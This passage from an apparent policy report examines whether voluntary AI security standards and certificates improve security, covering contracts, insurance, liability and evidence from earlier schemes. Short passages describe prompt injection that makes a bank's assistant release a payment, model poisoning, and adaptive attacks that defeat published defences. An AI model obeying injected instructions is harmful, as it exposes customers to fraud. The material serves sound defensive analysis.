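A certificate can even indicate that its holder is less trustworthy. Benjamin Edelman (2006), in *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, studied websites that displayed a privacy seal from TRUSTe, then the best-known issuer. Edelman compared a list of more than 500,000 popular sites with safety ratings from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software checked sites' downloads for spyware and signed up with new email addresses to see whether spam followed. By these ratings, 5.4% of the certified sites were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of the others. The difference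 remained when Edelman looked only at more complex commercial sites.

Economists call this adverse selection. Suppose a certificate costs £20,000 and involves little checking. A well-known bank might gain only £10,000 in extra business from it, because customers already trust the bank. An obscure firm with weak security might gain £50,000, so only the obscure firm buys the certificate. If the assessor ran serious tests and the weak firm had to spend another £60,000 to pass them, that firm would no longer buy the certificate, but an equally obscure firm with good security still would.

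Edelman's evidence fits this explanation. BBBOnLine was more selective about whom it certified, and sites with its seal were slightly more trustworthy than average. The US Federal Trade Commission later alleged that TRUSTe had skipped its promised annual check more than 1,000 times between 2006 and 2013, and TRUSTe settled in 2014.

The comparison with AI security has limits. TRUSTe certified privacy practices, whereas SiteAdvisor mostly measured spam and spyware. Nearly 95% of the certified sites were trustworthy, and the study doesn't show that certification made any site worse. But its findings are a good reason to ask how many applicants a scheme rejects and how often it withdraws a certificate. Assessors also still have an incentive to be lenient, because the firm they assess usually chooses and pays them.

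### What red-team tests can prove

Even under stricter testing, a system that passes every test can still be vulnerable to attack. Suppose a red team makes 1,000 attempts at prompt injection on the bank's assistant and they all fail. If the attempts are independent and typical of real attacks, the testers can be 95% confident only that the success rate is below about 3 ÷ 1,000, or 0.3% per attempt. If the rate were 0.3%, an attacker who also made 1,000 attempts would have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

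Real attackers also adapt to the defences they face. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) examined 12 published defences against prompt injection and related attacks. For most of them, the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. Attacks tailored to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

A red-team report is more useful if it lists who the testers were, how long they had, what they knew about the system and what they tried. A failed test is more informative than a pass, because one working attack is enough to show a weakness. ETSI recommends independent testers with skills relevant to the system, but does not require them.

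### The case for certificates anyway

Defenders of certification can reply that even an audit of processes makes a firm write things down and put someone in charge. To pass, the bank has to list its models, record their versions, name the people responsible and practise its response to an incident. After a suspected poisoning, staff could use those records to find which data went into which version and who could restore an older one, whereas a firm that has never been audited may spend the first day finding out who is responsible for the model.

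This is a real benefit even if the auditor misses some weaknesses, and it is closer to what ISO/IEC 42001 is meant to provide than a guarantee that certified AI is secure. But records help only if somebody uses them, and a firm can buy template policies shortly before an audit and ignore them afterwards. An auditor can make this harder by picking a recent incident and asking staff to trace it through the records. Whether audited firms then suffer fewer attacks is a separate question, and older schemes such as Cyber Essentials provide better evidence on it than the new AI certificates.

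### Who will do the assessments

Good assessments need people who can read a threat model, attack a language model and follow audit rules. Such people are scarce, and AI companies also want to hire them. Demand could rise further, since an EU programme may lead to mandatory technical audits of highly capable models before deployment (Woollacott, 2026, *Capgemini to lead EU consortium for AI safety and cyber risk assessment*).

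The UK government has treated the shortage partly as a business opportunity. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counted more than 524 companies in the country's AI assurance market, which contributed about £1.01 billion to the economy in 2024. The department thought the contribution could exceed £18.8 billion by 2035 if barriers to AI adoption fell, which would require growth of about 30% a year. It also said that independent assessors made up a relatively small part of the market and faced numerous barriers. The market's size is therefore a poor guide to how many independent assessments the country could carry out.

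Some work on assurance continued in 2026. Computer Weekly's *UK government launches AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium* (2026) reported in June that the government had set up the consortium with BCS, the professional body for computing. The government has since changed, and the roadmap's web page now has a label saying that the roadmap was published under the Starmer government of 2024 to 2026. The label does not mean that the roadmap has been withdrawn.

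The present government's intentions are less clear. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) summarises the October package as spreading AI's opportunities, expanding British AI firms and protecting the country from threats. The summary does not mention assurance. Responsibility for AI has also moved. In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) spoke as AI minister for the Cabinet Office and a new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. An assessment company deciding whether to train more staff would have reason to wait for a firmer commitment.

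## How a voluntary standard gains force through contracts, insurance and law

Firms have more reason to pay for a security assessment if a customer, an insurer or a court will want to see the results. In AI security, the strongest pressure has come from customers. Microsoft demands outside assurance from companies that supply it with AI systems, and a US law requires the Pentagon to write AI security rules for its contractors. Insurers have more often excluded AI losses than rewarded good AI security, and the American laws that reward firms for following a framework do little for AI security in particular.

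### How EN 304 223 reaches suppliers

Under the due diligence provision in EN 304 223 (5.1.2-7), providers that follow the standard should check their own providers, so one buyer's decision can affect companies it has never dealt with. Suppose the bank buys its fraud detection from a small software firm that rents servers from a cloud company. If the bank asks the firm to follow EN 304 223, the firm should ask the cloud company to follow it too.

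ETSI also requires the software firm to evaluate the downloaded model again before using it. If the model is poorly documented, the firm must justify in writing why it chose that model and share the explanation with end-users. The firm's cloud contract should support the standard's requirements on infrastructure, such as access controls. The firm should also help end-users during and after a security incident, under a process agreed in their contracts.

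A small firm can ask a large cloud company for all this but can rarely make it change its standard terms. If the cloud company refused, the software firm could still conform to the standard.

The supplier's obligations also depend on the contract's wording. If the bank's contract requires the supplier to "conform to EN 304 223", the supplier must keep logs but may leave them unanalysed if it has good reason. If the contract requires the supplier to follow every provision, including the recommendations, failing to analyse the logs is a breach.

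No published tender or contract seems to cite EN 304 223, though most commercial contracts are private. Crown Commercial Service, the UK's central purchasing body, does not name any AI security standard in its *Buyer's Guidance* on AI, which was probably written before the government published its code in January 2025. A related government code covers how company boards should manage cyber risk. According to the law firm DAC Beachcroft, the government named procurement requirements and legislation as firmer options if few organisations adopted that code.

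### Buyers that already set AI terms

Microsoft's *Supplier Security & Privacy Assurance (SSPA) Program Guide* (2026) is the clearest example from a large company. A supplier that provides AI systems to Microsoft, or runs them on its behalf, must declare each year that it meets Microsoft's data protection requirements, which include a section on AI. It must also back up its answers on AI with either an independent assessment, which it pays for, or an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. Microsoft's purchasing software checks each supplier's status, and a supplier marked "red" gets no new orders covered by the programme.

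A company that sells AI to Microsoft therefore has a strong commercial reason to get a certificate that no law requires. But it could get the certificate without anyone testing its product for prompt injection. Microsoft covers security in a separate section of its requirements, where it may accept a general security audit.

The US General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the federal government, has proposed AI contract terms in a March 2026 draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems*. The draft would require contractors to provide documentation consistent with NIST's AI Risk Management Framework on request. They could use existing commercial documents, so the reference to NIST might change little. The draft's deadlines are more demanding. Contractors would have to report incidents within 72 hours of discovery and keep the relevant logs for at least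 90 days after an incident. EN 304 223 sets neither period, so a contract can add time limits that a standard leaves out.

GSA revised the draft in June. Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026) says that the new version applies when a large language model processes government data. Contractors would have to exercise due diligence over the companies that develop, operate and integrate the model, either by passing duties on to them or by having them attest that they meet the requirements. *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026) notes that some of these companies may not be party to the government's contract.

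PSC (2026), the contractors' main trade association, called this unworkable for developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download. A consultancy that builds a chatbot on such a model may have no contract with the developer and nobody to ask for an attestation. GSA could instead let the consultancy run its own tests on the model, much as EN 304 223 requires. The clause was still a proposal when comments closed on 3 August 2026.

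Congress passed a defence law in December 2025 that requires the Pentagon to write a security framework for the AI it buys and impose it on contractors. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), covers data poisoning, tampering, theft, continuous monitoring and incident reporting. The framework must draw on NIST's SP 800 series as far as possible and extend the Pentagon's existing scheme for assessing contractors' security, the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC). Officials must also weigh the framework's security benefits against how much it would slow AI development.

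The AI security framework discussed in Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026) could make NIST's voluntary guidance a condition of doing business with the Pentagon, though perhaps not soon. The paper notes that Congress set no deadline for the framework and required only a progress report, due in June 2026. CMMC, the Pentagon's cybersecurity certification programme for contractors, began with a law for the 2020 fiscal year and was not final until autumn 2025. Crowell & Moring expects the new rules to influence security well beyond defence because the Pentagon buys so much.

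Freshfields' *AI supply chain and security* notes that some companies accepted earlier defence security terms without investing enough to understand or meet them. Those that did invest gained a competitive advantage, and Freshfields expects something similar with AI. But a buyer that never checks compliance may reward companies that accepted the terms without meeting them.

### Insurance

An insurer can pressure firms to follow a standard by asking about it before selling a policy, charging less to firms that follow it, or contesting a claim if a firm's answers were false. No insurer seems to have published a policy or application form that names an AI security standard.

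Exclusions have spread faster. In January 2026, the Insurance Services Office, the part of the data company Verisk that writes standard policy wording, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. These policies cover claims for injury and property damage, among other things. Big I's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* describes strong interest from insurers. The exclusions' definition of generative AI covers models that can create content or responses, such as text, images or code. They would probably apply to the bank's complaints assistant but not to its fraud model, which only produces a score.

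Jones Day's *AEye on Coverage* (2026) argues that a firm with such an exclusion in one policy may still be covered for some AI losses by others, including cyber insurance and insurance against errors in technology services. But Fenwick, another law firm, finds that insurers that address AI more often exclude it than explicitly cover it.

An insurance exclusion applies whether or not the bank has good security. It gives the bank a reason to prevent losses it would now have to pay for itself, but no particular reason to follow EN 304 223.

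Cyber insurance may offer a stronger incentive. Kovrr's *Does Cyber Insurance Cover AI Incidents?* (2026) reports that some insurers cap AI losses at about a tenth of the policy's limit, while others sell explicit AI cover and base the price on documented governance. If the bank had a £10 million policy with a cap of a tenth, it would have to pay £4 million of a £5 million AI loss itself. If its insurer priced by governance instead, an assessment against EN 304 223 might lower its premium. Kovrr sells software for measuring cyber risk, so it would benefit if insurers asked for such evidence. Without figures on how often attacks succeed, it is also hard to work out how large a discount any standard deserves.

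### Reasonable care in court

In a negligence case, a court has to decide whether the defendant took reasonable care. Judges and jurors are rarely security experts, so both sides can use published standards to show what a careful firm would have done.

Suppose a customer loses money because a hidden instruction made a bank's AI assistant release a payment. The customer's expert could cite the requirement in EN 304 223 to give an AI system only the permissions it needs, and show that the assistant had more. The bank could reply that no defence stops every prompt injection, or that tighter permissions would not have prevented this loss. It would struggle to argue that the danger was unforeseeable, because ETSI warned of it in a free document.

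A standard is only evidence, and a court can demand more than an industry normally does. In the American case *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), an appeals court held tugboat owners liable for not having working radios, which would have warned the crews of a storm, even though the industry had no general custom of carrying them. A court also need not accept a bank's own risk tolerance. A bank that rejected a control after counting only its own losses could conform to EN 304 223 and still lose the case.

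No well-known judgment applies an AI security standard in this way. KPMG's *Cybersecurity* (2026) suggests that regulators and others may start using NIST's Cyber AI Profile as a benchmark for diligence. That is a reasonable prediction, but the profile would be an awkward benchmark for now because it is still a draft and its priorities are adjustable.

### Laws that reward following a framework

Some American states explicitly link frameworks to liability through safe harbour laws, which protect firms from some or all liability if they meet set conditions.

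| Law | Status | Frameworks it accepts | Benefit to the firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ohio's cybersecurity safe harbour | In force since November 2018 | General security frameworks, such as SP 800-53 and the ISO/IEC 27000 family | A defence against negligence and similar claims over data breaches |
| Texas's law for small businesses | In force since September 2025 | Much the same, plus "other similar frameworks" | No punitive damages after a breach |
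| Texas's AI law | In force since January 2026 | NIST's generative AI profile or another recognised AI risk framework | A defence if the firm's own review finds a violation |
| Colorado's 2024 AI law | Replaced before it took effect | NIST's AI Risk Management Framework | A way to show reasonable care |

The Ohio Revised Code's *Safe harbor requirements* (2018) apply to a firm that creates, maintains and complies with a written security programme. The programme must "reasonably" conform to a listed framework and suit the firm's size, resources and data. When a framework changes, the firm has a year to conform to the new version. The full list of frameworks in the Code's *Businesses Maintaining Recognized Cybersecurity Programs* contains nothing specific to AI.

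Ohio's definition of a data breach also excludes many attacks on AI, because someone must access and acquire personal data. The bank could not use this defence if a gang poisoned its model to approve fraudulent payments. If a prompt injection made the assistant reveal customers' records, the bank probably could use the defence, even if its programme was based on a framework that never mentions AI. The customers' lawyers might reply that the programme had to protect against "any anticipated threats", and that these now include prompt injection.

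The *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* mentions AI frameworks directly but gives companies only limited protection for following them. It bans certain uses of AI, such as intentionally encouraging self-harm or unlawfully discriminating on purpose. Substantially complying with NIST's generative AI profile gives a company a defence only if it discovers the violation through an internal review. A company also has a defence if it finds the violation through testing, including red teaming, even if it follows no framework.

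The law took effect on 1 January 2026 (Texas Legislature, 2025). Only the attorney general can sue under it, and must first give the company 60 days to fix the problem. Penalties range from $10,000 to $200,000 per violation, with up to $40,000 a day for a continuing one. But the law contains no general duty to protect AI systems against attack, so it gives the bank little reason to improve its defences against poisoning.

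Colorado's law would have gone further by requiring firms that used AI for important decisions, such as lending, to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Firms could have shown such care with a risk-management programme consistent with NIST's framework, as Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) explains. The governor signed a replacement on 14 May 2026, about six weeks before the original was due to take effect. The new law will take effect on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by the AI company x.AI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

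The replacement drops the duty of care, the risk-management programmes and the defences based on them. It focuses on telling consumers about automated decisions and letting them ask for human review. Firms that adopted NIST's framework mainly for legal protection in Colorado now have to decide whether to keep it for other reasons.

### Do safe harbours reward paperwork?

Critics worry that a firm will write a programme for legal protection without changing its systems. In *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* (2026), Shook, Hardy & Bacon welcomes Colorado's move to clear rules in place of "papering defenses" through assessments and frameworks. Safe harbours can also shift losses to victims. If a firm in Ohio proves its defence, a customer whose data was stolen may recover nothing from a negligence claim.

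To qualify for Ohio's safe harbour in data breach lawsuits, a firm has to comply with its cybersecurity programme as well as write it, so a customer's lawyer can ask for logs, training records and test results. But this requirement makes the protection less certain. Vorys' *Ohio Enacts Cybersecurity Safe Harbor Law for Data Breach Litigation* points out that many of the frameworks the law accepts, including NIST's, have no standard certification process, so even a conscientious firm may have trouble proving that it conforms.

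The best argument for safe harbours is that they give smaller firms a reason to start and a clear place to begin. A small shop told to take "reasonable care" may not know what to do first. The Texas Legislature's *Cybersecurity Program* (2025) sets different requirements by size:

- **Fewer than 20 employees:** simplified requirements, including password policies and staff training
- **20 to 99 employees:** moderate requirements, including a basic set of controls from the non-profit Center for Internet Security
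- **100 to 249 employees:** a full recognised framework

A shop with 15 employees could probably do this without hiring a specialist. It also has more reason to do so than before. Workplace Privacy Report's *Texas Enacts Liability Shield from Punitive Damages for Certain Small Businesses* (2025) finds that lawyers now sue small and midsize firms over breaches that affect relatively few people.

Texas also protects victims better than Ohio does, because customers can still recover their actual losses. If a firm would otherwise owe $200,000 in compensation and $300,000 in punitive damages, the Texas safe harbour would leave it owing only the $200,000.

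Protection from punitive damages is a weak incentive, however. Texas courts award them only for fraud, malice or gross negligence, so a firm that had seriously followed a security programme would rarely face them anyway. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Texas Provides Small Businesses with Limited Immunity for Some Data Breaches* similarly concludes that the law does little to change firms' calculations. A smaller benefit that is easier to claim, such as an insurance discount for passing a short technical check, might persuade more firms to act.

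### Wide citation and better security

SP 800-53 appears in Ohio and Texas law, and the Pentagon's AI framework must draw on the wider SP 800 series. Lawmakers have good practical reasons to choose a familiar document that assessors are already trained to use. But each citation makes the document more familiar, and so more likely to be cited again, whether or not it prevents attacks.

Counting certificates has a similar limitation. If 1,000 of Microsoft's suppliers obtained ISO/IEC 42001 certificates, that would show that Microsoft's terms had changed what suppliers buy. To find out whether the suppliers had become more secure, Microsoft would need to compare the number of successful attacks on them before and after certification, ideally alongside similar companies that its terms did not cover. Even then, reported attacks might rise at first, because suppliers that keep better logs detect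 more attacks.

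## What earlier voluntary cybersecurity schemes changed

Studies that compare similar companies before and after certification are rare, even for security schemes that have run for more than ten years. Most published evidence compares organisations that joined a scheme with those that didn't. Careful organisations are more likely to join, so members can look safer than non-members even if the scheme does nothing.

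### How a useless certificate can look effective

Suppose there are 1,000 careful firms and 1,000 careless ones. In a typical year, 1% of the careful firms and 5% of the careless ones suffer a successful attack. A certificate that changes nothing then goes on sale, and 80% of the careful firms and 20% of the careless ones buy it:

- attacks on the 1,000 certified firms = 800 × 0.01 + 200 × 0.05 = 18
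- attacks on the 1,000 uncertified firms = 200 × 0.01 + 800 × 0.05 = 42

The certified firms suffer 57% fewer attacks, but firms that were already more secure may have been more likely to seek certification. Schemes can also attract the less trustworthy, as TRUSTe's privacy seals did with websites.

A randomised trial would remove this bias, but nobody seems to have run one. A government could offer free certification to firms chosen at random and compare all of them, including those that decline, with firms that got no offer. Suppose the offer raises the share of certified firms from 10% to 60% and lowers the share that suffer a successful attack from 4.5% to 4.0%. The fall comes from the half of the firms that certified because of the offer, so certification cut their risk by one percentage point (0.5 ÷ 0.5). Successful attacks are so rare that the trial would need about 25,000 firms in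 each group to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference.

A cheaper design follows firms before and after they join, alongside similar firms that stay out. This accounts for constant differences between firms, such as a long-standing habit of caution, but not for changes that happen just as a firm joins. For example, if a firm hires a good security manager who then applies for the certificate, any improvement in security may be mostly due to the manager.

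Researchers can also look for a rule that pushes some firms into a scheme for reasons unrelated to how cautious they are. For example, if a buyer required a certificate only for contracts above £100,000, suppliers with contracts just above and just below that limit should otherwise be much alike.

### The code for connected devices

In October 2018, the UK government published a voluntary code of 13 guidelines for makers of connected consumer devices, such as cameras, speakers and smart locks. ETSI turned it into a Technical Specification in 2019 and a European Standard, EN 303 645, in 2020, the same route the AI code later took.

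On 29 April 2024, three of the 13 guidelines became law for devices sold to UK consumers, under the Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure (PSTI) regime. Makers may not ship devices with a shared default password. They must also publish a way to report security faults and state how long the device will receive security updates.

The duty on reporting faults is the easiest to study from outside, because anyone can look for a vulnerability disclosure policy on a maker's website. Such a policy explains how security researchers can report a fault and what the maker will do about it. The consultancy Copper Horse has looked for these policies every year since 2018 on behalf of the IoT Security Foundation, an industry body. The IoT Security Foundation's *New IoTSF research identifies poor security practice of producers of connected products* reports that in August 2018, two months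 before the code, 32 of 331 makers had some kind of disclosure scheme. Panesar, Neve and colleagues (2026), in *The State of Vulnerability Disclosure Usage in Global Consumer IoT in 2025*, give the full series:

| Year | Share of makers with a policy | Status of the UK rules |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 9.7% | Before the final code |
| 2019 | 13.3% | Voluntary code |
| 2020 | 18.9% | Voluntary code and EN 303 645 |
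| 2021 | 21.6% | Voluntary; government preparing a law |
| 2022 | 27.1% | Voluntary; law passed in December |
| 2023 | 24.0% | Law passed but not yet in force |
| 2024 | 35.6% | Law in force from April |
| 2025 | 40.5% | Law in force |

The share almost tripled between 2018 and 2022, under the voluntary code. It fell in 2023 mostly because the sample changed. Copper Horse added many makers that year, and 95% of them had no disclosure practice, according to a summary by the trade association ASHB.

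### Did the code or the law cause the rise?

The jump of nearly 12 percentage points in 2024 is weak evidence that the law raised the share, because it starts from the year in which the new makers pulled the average down. From 2022 to 2024 the share rose by about 4.2 points a year, compared with 4.4 points a year between 2018 and 2022. The share reached 40.5% in 2025, close to the figure of just under 40% that Copper Horse had projected in 2022 by extrapolating the earlier trend.

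The law may still have had more effect than this suggests, because the later samples include more obscure makers, which are less likely to have a policy. In 2025, 16 of the 68 newly added makers (24%) had a policy, compared with 183 of the 423 that stayed in the sample (43%). Among the makers that stayed, 24 gained a policy and five lost theirs.

There is better evidence that the law changed what policies contain. Copper Horse also checks whether a maker gives any timeline for acknowledging and resolving reports, as the UK law requires. The share of makers with both a policy and a timeline more than doubled in 2024, then rose from 21% to 28% in 2025. Panesar and colleagues found that some new policies cite the UK law by name, and that some are in the legal section of a website, where a security researcher may not think to look.

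The rise before 2024 is harder to credit to the code. The code was open to every maker, so there was no comparison group, and disclosure policies were becoming more common in the software industry anyway. Makers' choices in these years were not purely voluntary either. California had a law on connected devices from January 2020, and IoT Alliance Australia's *IoTSF makes a case for mandatory consumer IoT security* (2020) describes how the IoT Security Foundation was already arguing for mandatory rules in March 2020 because 86.7% of makers gave researchers no way to report a fault. A maker that published a policy in 2021 might have been following the code or preparing for the law.

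Shops offer a rough comparison between countries. Copper Horse picks popular devices at large retailers and checks whether their makers have a policy. These shares come from its counts for each shop:

| Shops in | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| UK | 73% | 86% |
| Rest of Europe | 61% | 77% |
| United States | 45% | 78% |

The UK had the highest share in both years, which is consistent with the law having an effect. But the US, which had no equivalent national law, had by far the largest rise. Some of that rise came from a change in the sample, because Copper Horse checked up to 29 makers per shop in 2024 and no more than 15 in 2025. The UK law may also have helped American shoppers, since a maker that writes a policy for one country has little reason to hide it in others.

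These shares are much higher than the worldwide figure because best-selling brands are more likely to have a policy. Similarly, Consumer Reports' *Who Ya’ Gonna Call?* found that 72% of 75 makers of popular devices had an easily discoverable security contact. The makers without one are mostly smaller brands, though the IoT Security Foundation's *The State of Vulnerability Disclosure Usage in Global Consumer IoT in 2024* (2024) also names makers of security products among them.

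The voluntary code clearly failed to get basic security information to buyers. In a market study of 345 products for the UK government, researchers checked online listings, packaging and manuals for information on passwords, updates and fault reporting. No more than 8% of products in any product group had information on any of the three. The study had no comparison group, but shares this close to zero leave little room for the code to have had an effect.

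A published policy also doesn't show that anyone reads the reports. The exercise company Peloton handled only 11% of reports within the times recommended by HackerOne, the platform that hosts its policy. The kitchen appliance brand Tefal printed a link to its policy in product manuals, but the link no longer worked by 2025. Even a maker that reads every report has to get repairs onto customers' devices, and a manager at the security company Qualys objected in ITPro's *Practicality of UK government’s cyber bill criticised by industry experts* that some devices can't receive them automatically. None of the surveys measured whether criminals broke into fewer devices.

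### Cyber Essentials on paper

Cyber Essentials, a UK government certificate launched in 2014, covers ordinary computer security rather than devices. An organisation must have firewalls, secure settings, limits on user accounts, protection against malware, and prompt security updates. At the basic level, it answers a questionnaire that an assessor checks. At the higher level, Cyber Essentials Plus, an assessor also tests a sample of its systems.

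Such, Ciholas and colleagues, in *Basic Cyber Hygiene*, asked whether the five controls would stop the attacks they are meant to stop, namely those that an outsider can carry out over the internet with widely available tools. They drew 200 software vulnerabilities at random from 10,488 that had become public in the previous two years. They then studied the networks of four small and medium-sized firms: a financial company, a scientific services firm, a web developer and a hotel. Of the 200 vulnerabilities, 137 affected at least one of the firms. Two researchers independently judged what would happen if the firm applied the controls:

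| Result | Vulnerabilities | Share of 137 |
|---|---|---|
| Fully mitigated | 95 | 69.3% |
| Partly mitigated | 40 | 29.2% |
| Not mitigated | 2 | 1.5% |

In 38 of the 40 partial cases, the firm would remain exposed until the software's maker released a patch. Installing updates promptly contributed to more of the successes than any other control.

This is good evidence that the controls are well chosen, but much weaker evidence about the certificate, because nobody attacked the firms' systems and the researchers assumed the firms applied the controls almost perfectly. An Oxford University study, *The Relative Effectiveness of widely used Risk Controls*, separates the risk that remains because a control has gaps from the risk that remains because a firm applies it badly. Such and colleagues tested only for the first kind of risk. They also left out phishing, dishonest staff and attackers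 who choose a particular target.

Pye Tait Consulting's *Cyber Essentials Scheme Impact Evaluation* (2024), written for the UK government, presents this research more favourably. It cites an earlier report on the same research and says the controls mitigated 99% of vulnerabilities, while none were mitigated without them. In the published paper, the total comes near 99% only if partial mitigation counts. The comparison with having no controls is also unrealistic, because most firms would have antivirus software and some updates without any certificate.

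### What the government's evaluation could measure

Pye Tait Consulting surveyed 606 current or former certificate holders and 516 organisations that had never held a certificate. It had considered following organisations before and after certification, but comparing the two groups was quicker. It did not try to count attacks, because they are infrequent and victims may not want to disclose them.

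Among certificate holders, 82% were confident that the controls had improved their protection against common threats, and 76% had taken further security measures. They rated their worry about a successful attack at 5.8 out of 10, compared with 3.7 among organisations without a certificate. The evaluators took this as a sign of greater awareness among certificate holders, but worried organisations may be more likely to seek a certificate.

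Certificate holders also rated how far they would have applied each control without the scheme, and the average ratings ranged from 8.4 to 9.2 out of 10. If these ratings are accurate, the scheme changed little. The evaluators reasonably suspect that people overestimate what they would have done, and some interviews support this suspicion. For example, one large company discovered through the scheme that 500 to 600 of its machines were nearing the end of their supported life.

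The sample is another weakness. Certification companies passed the survey on to their customers, so the response rate is unknown, and satisfied customers may have been more likely to reply. In the comparison group, only 6% of the organisations contacted by phone took part, and some refused because they did not want to discuss their security with a stranger.

### The insurance figures

The most widely quoted evidence for Cyber Essentials comes from insurance claims. The evaluation cites NCSC's finding that certified organisations made 80% fewer claims in 2022 than uncertified ones with the same policy. In later data, the difference was 92%. The UK minister responsible said "we can now prove" the scheme's benefits in an October 2024 speech, *Cyber Essentials 10 years on*.

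Claims are a better measure than opinions because they reflect actual losses. But the published figures do not show whether anyone adjusted for size, industry or earlier security. In the invented example above, selection alone could produce a gap of 79% if careless firms suffered ten times as many attacks as careful ones, and 90% of careful firms but only 10% of careless ones bought the certificate. Selection that strong is possible but seems unlikely, so the controls probably explain part of the gap.

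The type of insurance may also explain some of the difference in claims. NCSC says the 92% figure comes from the provider of the free cover included with the certificate, which is limited to £25,000 and to organisations with a turnover below £20 million. Firms are probably more likely to forget to claim on a small free policy than on one they paid for. An insurer could test this by comparing certified and uncertified firms that bought the same cover at the same price, ideally including their claims from before certification.

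The evaluation gives little support to another claim the minister made on the day it was published, that organisations that require the certificate from other companies have fewer incidents involving those companies. Of 315 certificate holders that used the scheme to manage suppliers' risks, 8% had noticed fewer incidents, 35% had not, and 57% could not tell.

### How many organisations hold the certificate

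Few organisations hold a Cyber Essentials certificate, which limits what the scheme can do for the country even if the certificate is very effective. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reported that just over 31,000 organisations had one in February 2024, fewer than 1% of those eligible. *Cyber Essentials statistics*, published by CyberSmart, which sells certification, reports 46,245 certificates in the year to June 2026, equivalent to under 1% of all UK businesses or about 3.3% of those with employees. The true shares are a little lower because one organisation can hold several certificates.

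Smaller businesses are much less likely to hold the certificate. In 2023, about 31% of large private businesses held it, compared with 12.6% of medium-sized ones, 3.8% of small ones and 0.2% of those with fewer than ten staff. The smallest businesses are also the least likely to have their own security staff, so the scheme mostly misses the organisations that could learn most from it.

Self-reported figures are much higher. In the latest wave of the UK government's *Cyber security longitudinal survey*, which covers larger organisations, 30% of businesses reported adhering to Cyber Essentials, up from 23% a year earlier. Some of them may apply the controls without paying for the certificate. That would be good for security, but it would make comparisons of certified and uncertified firms harder to interpret, because many uncertified firms would also have the controls in place.

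### ISO/IEC 27001 and breaches

ISO/IEC 27001 is older and better known internationally, but good evidence on whether it prevents breaches is even scarcer. Academic studies of the certificate have mostly looked at share prices, profits and managers' reasons for seeking it. No well-controlled study seems to have compared breaches at certified firms, before and after certification, with breaches at similar uncertified firms.

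In the Cyber Essentials evaluation, 42% of the 53 organisations that held ISO/IEC 27001 but not Cyber Essentials said they met only some of the five basic controls. The sample is small, but the result is unsurprising because ISO/IEC 27001 certifies a management system. Smaller firms may struggle to get ISO/IEC 27001 certification at all. Such and colleagues cite a study in which many of the standard's requirements were unattainable for medium-sized companies.

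Angst and colleagues (2017) similarly found that buying more security technology did not in itself reduce data breaches at American hospitals. The technology helped more in hospitals that built it into their daily work than in those that adopted it largely for show. ISO/IEC 27001 auditors try to tell these two kinds of organisation apart, but how often they succeed is unknown.

### The Secure by Design pledge

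In May 2024, the US cybersecurity agency CISA launched a voluntary pledge for software makers. The first 68 signatories included Amazon Web Services, Cisco, Google and Microsoft, and more than 250 companies had signed by early 2025. Signatories promised to work towards seven goals within a year, including wider use of multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides a password), fewer default passwords, and a published vulnerability disclosure policy.

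The goals were concrete, but each company chose its own measures and reported its own results. CISA set no common baseline and does not appear to have compared signatories with other software makers. The signatories' reports therefore can't be used to determine which changes the pledge caused.

Amazon Web Services, for example, reported that more than 750,000 of its customers' most powerful accounts had added multi-factor authentication between April and October 2024. This is a large and probably valuable change, but the company had announced in October 2023, seven months before the pledge, that it would begin to require it.

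Another of the goals would also complicate any later study, because signatories promised to publish fuller records of the vulnerabilities in their products. If a company kept this promise, its software could seem less secure than before, so researchers would have to look at the types of vulnerability and the damage they caused as well as how many were reported.

### A chemical industry programme with better data

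Chemical companies offer a better test of self-regulation because American factories have had to report toxic emissions since the late 1980s, whether or not they belong to a voluntary scheme. After a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, the industry created Responsible Care, a set of principles and codes on safety and pollution. The main American trade association made it a condition of membership, but in its early years the programme had no outside audits, and the association did not expel members for poor performance.

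In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox tracked emissions from members and non-members between 1987 and 1996, adjusting for factory size and type. Companies with worse pollution were more likely to join. Members did not improve faster than non-members, and the evidence suggested they improved more slowly. King and Lenox compared rates of improvement as well as levels, so the members' poor starting point does not by itself explain the result.

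Gamper-Rabindran and Finger later used data up to 2001 and statistical methods designed to correct for selection. They found in one study that the programme raised members' toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16% relative to similar plants, and in another that it cut accidents by roughly two-thirds. One plausible explanation is that an explosion can destroy the company's own plant and kill its workers, while neighbours bear most of the harm from pollution. If so, a voluntary security scheme should work better against attacks that cost the firm money than against those that mainly hurt its customers.

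### When voluntary schemes changed practice

The clearest successes involved a specific, easy action that outsiders could check and buyers cared about. Panesar and colleagues follow 48 makers of devices for businesses, and 44 of them have a vulnerability disclosure policy, even though the UK's law is aimed at consumer products. That share is more than twice the share among consumer brands, though the 48 companies are not a random sample. Business customers can ask about security before they sign a contract, which people buying a smart kettle rarely do.

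Buyers also drove adoption of Cyber Essentials. Asked their main reason for first getting the certificate, 35% of holders said a government contract required it, which was the most common answer. On average, holders said a third of the contracts they had signed in the past year required it. The scheme spread furthest where contracts most often required it, and it barely reached the very small firms that seldom face such requirements.

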